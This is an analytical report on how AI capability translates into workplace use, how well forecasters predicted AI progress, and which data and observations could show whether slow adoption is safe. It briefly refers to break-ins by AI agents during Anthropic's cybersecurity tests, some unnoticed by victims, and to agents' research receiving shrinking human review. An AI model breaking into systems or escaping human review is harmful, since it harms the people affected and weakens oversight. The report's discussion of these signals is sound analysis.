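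A hypothetical clerk has four tasks of equal length, with feasibility scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which average 87.5 per cent. If Claude does one task alone, helps with another and is not used for the other two, coverage is (1 + 0.5) / 4, or 37.5 per cent. The gap is 50 percentage points, but 12.5 of these arise only because shared work gets half weight. Some of the gap would therefore remain even if the clerk used Claude for everything.

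In computer and mathematical occupations, feasibility was 94 per cent and coverage 33 per cent. The feasibility scores reflect language models as of early 2023, so they probably leave out much of what newer models can do. Coverage leaves out work that people do with models from companies other than Anthropic. The first omission would make the measured gap too small, and the second would make it too large. A high feasibility score does not mean that a model is reliable enough for the job. Authorising drug refills is scored as fully feasible, yet Anthropic had not seen Claude used for it, possibly because of the law or the risk of mistakes.

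Surveys of workers suggest such obstacles matter. Bick and colleagues found that some feasibility scores explain roughly half of the variation in AI use across occupations. Medical secretaries use AI much less than the scores predict (16.8 per cent, compared with a predicted 61 per cent), probably because they handle sensitive records. Special education teachers use it about twice as much as predicted. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests part of the gap closes as people gain experience.

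In a survey linked to its usage data, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users how much of their work AI could already do on its own. Their estimates were higher than coverage but lower than theoretical feasibility. About 30 per cent of these users have computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of US employees, so they are not typical workers. Anthropic also says chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more of the work consists of long tasks for agents.

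If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer people, hiring will fall before unemployment rises. Anthropic's March study found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, although it could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate 14 per cent lower than in 2022, but this result was barely statistically significant. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude later described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Weak demand can also reduce hiring, so forecasters need to compare hiring in exposed jobs with hiring in others.

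### Research speed, prices and incidents

Research inside AI companies could speed up well before the rest of the economy changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents' working hours at the company outnumbered employees' by 6 to 1 in August 2026. Code per person, sales per representative and the number of contracts processed all rose. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Human attention now limits what the company gets from its agents, so agent hours are a poor measure of how much research has sped up.

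Outsiders learn about research speed mainly from what companies choose to publish, and they disagree about what faster research would lead to. To find out where they disagree, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments, what they would expect to happen next in several hypothetical cases. In surveys like this, forecasters have to say what a result would mean before they know the result. The sample was too small to show what experts in general believe.

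Some forecasters combine several indicators. The AI Futures Project built a model that predicts when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally relied on METR's time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports better modelling and evidence, but the predicted dates are only slightly earlier.

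Asset prices can move as soon as investors expect AI to be profitable, even if firms have not yet reorganised. But they reflect expected profits, and competition could pass most of the gains from a very capable model on to customers. Prices are also volatile. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected leading AI companies' value per employee to rise from 14.2 million dollars to 20 million by the end of 2030. The same expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would reach at least 21 million in 2026, and a 25 per cent chance that it would fall to 13 million or less. The change in a single year could therefore exceed five years of expected growth.

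Long-term interest rates are hard to interpret as a warning sign. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect a catastrophe. Either expectation should push rates up. A rise could therefore mean that investors foresee a boom or a disaster, or that governments and data-centre builders are borrowing more.

Incident reports can reveal what AI systems are able to do before the systems are widely adopted, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. But the number of reports is hard to interpret without knowing how much people use the systems. If incidents rise from 10 in a million agent tasks to 20 in four million, the count doubles while the rate halves. Victims may also fail to notice an incident, as two did in those tests, so better detection could raise the count even if agents behaved no worse.

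### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have often underestimated AI capability by a wide margin. One example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it was too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

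Few experts had expected AI models to saturate Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, as soon as they did. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy specialists and superforecasters. In its first surveys, 23 per cent of experts and 6 per cent of the public predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Models saturated Tier 4 more than four years before that date, although the comparison is inexact because the published forecast does not mention Tier 4.

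The median expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous mathematical problems known as the Millennium Prize Problems. Spread evenly over those years, that is only about 4 per cent a year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Experts had disagreed widely, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

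The same error appears in earlier and later surveys. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the results that AI later achieved on four measures, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent to one of these results, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Forecasters in the tournament overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology.

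In spring 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. On a hard programming benchmark, the median expert had forecast 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after that survey ended. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that this meant solving five problems, three of which earlier models had already solved.

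Forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They were about as accurate as the other half. The table gives some of the whole group's median forecasts.

| Measure | Value at time of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
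|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters' largest error was about AI revenue, a sign of adoption. They started from an outdated figure, but Epoch AI estimates that even with a better one, those who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only 19.2 billion dollars. Revenue is also a very indirect measure of national productivity. Revenue of 30 billion dollars is 0.03 per cent of a 100 trillion dollar world economy, so it could double several times without changing growth much.

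Forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the rating was OpenAI's own judgement and the laboratory trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit.

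Forecasts of everyday use have been much more accurate. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page, quotes the expert panel's forecasts that workers would use generative AI for 4 per cent of US work hours in 2025, 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030. A straight line between the first two forecasts gives 6 per cent for 2026. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the actual share was 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. It fell to 5.3 per cent in August.

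The experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics by years, but their forecasts of hours of use were close. If greater capability led quickly to wider use, they should have underestimated use as well. This supports the view that the delay between capability and use is long, at least for ordinary workers. The evidence from revenue suggests a shorter delay, perhaps because companies pay for agents whose work takes up few human hours. Mathematical ability may also be of little use in most jobs, in which case the same pattern would appear even without a delay.

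### Better data on use and incidents

Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index to measure how heavily each industry and region uses AI. AI providers already count the tokens their models process. Under the proposal, they would convert these counts into a common unit, remove details that identify customers, and report totals to the government. Unlike surveys that ask only whether a firm uses AI, the index could distinguish an industry where most subscriptions go unused from one where firms rely on AI every day.

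Token counts would still be a poor measure of value. A firm that switches to a more efficient model could do the same work with fewer tokens, and one that runs a downloaded model on its own computers might not appear in the counts. Brookings suggests that heavy use alongside weak productivity growth could mean GDP doesn't capture some of the benefits. It could equally mean that firms are using AI a lot and gaining little.

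Brookings also recommends asking workers which tasks they do with AI and linking their answers to payroll and productivity data. Bick and colleagues already collect such answers by showing each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asking which ones they do and which of those AI helps with. Asking about hours spent on redesign would also help reveal uncounted investment.

New laws will add evidence about harm. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires developers of the most advanced models to report safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require large developers to report critical ones within 72 hours from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Deadlines make it harder for a company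 to conceal an incident it has found, and auditors could check whether the company is looking for incidents. But undetected incidents will not be reported, and none of these requirements will show how much other firms use AI.

### Observations that would separate the four views

Forecasters would learn little from another year of ordinary growth, because people who expect a long delay, people who welcome slow adoption and people who think slow adoption conceals danger would all have predicted it. Forecasters would learn more from observations to which these groups assign very different probabilities.

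| Observation | View it supports | View it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Similar firms need far fewer staff hours to put each new model to use | The delay will be short | The delay will be long |
| Workers use AI for only about 8 per cent of their hours in 2027, and agents do little unsupervised work | The delay will be long | The delay will be short |
| Serious harm follows widespread use and smaller failures that people had time to fix | Slow adoption gives society time | Slow adoption conceals danger |
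| Serious harm comes from models that few people use, without smaller failures first | Slow adoption conceals danger | Slow adoption gives society time |

The condition about agents matters because a survey that measures only hours could miss the agents' work and make a short delay look long.

The test incidents described earlier partly fit both views about safety. They happened before most firms had reorganised around AI, but they did limited damage and led to investigations. Forecasters will learn more from the next such incidents if developers record whether earlier, smaller failures gave warning of them and whether the resulting fixes worked.

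Public disagreement about AI is partly about its capabilities. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91 per cent of Anthropic staff but only 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Better capability tests might therefore narrow the disagreement between the groups, but people who already accept that the models are capable need evidence about adoption and harm.

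Research inside AI companies could provide some warning signs. If Anthropic's agents produce more and more work but employees' limited attention slows finished research, the company has a bottleneck much like other firms', and society has more time to prepare. If finished research keeps speeding up while employees check a shrinking share of it, danger could grow quickly even though hospitals and insurers have barely changed.
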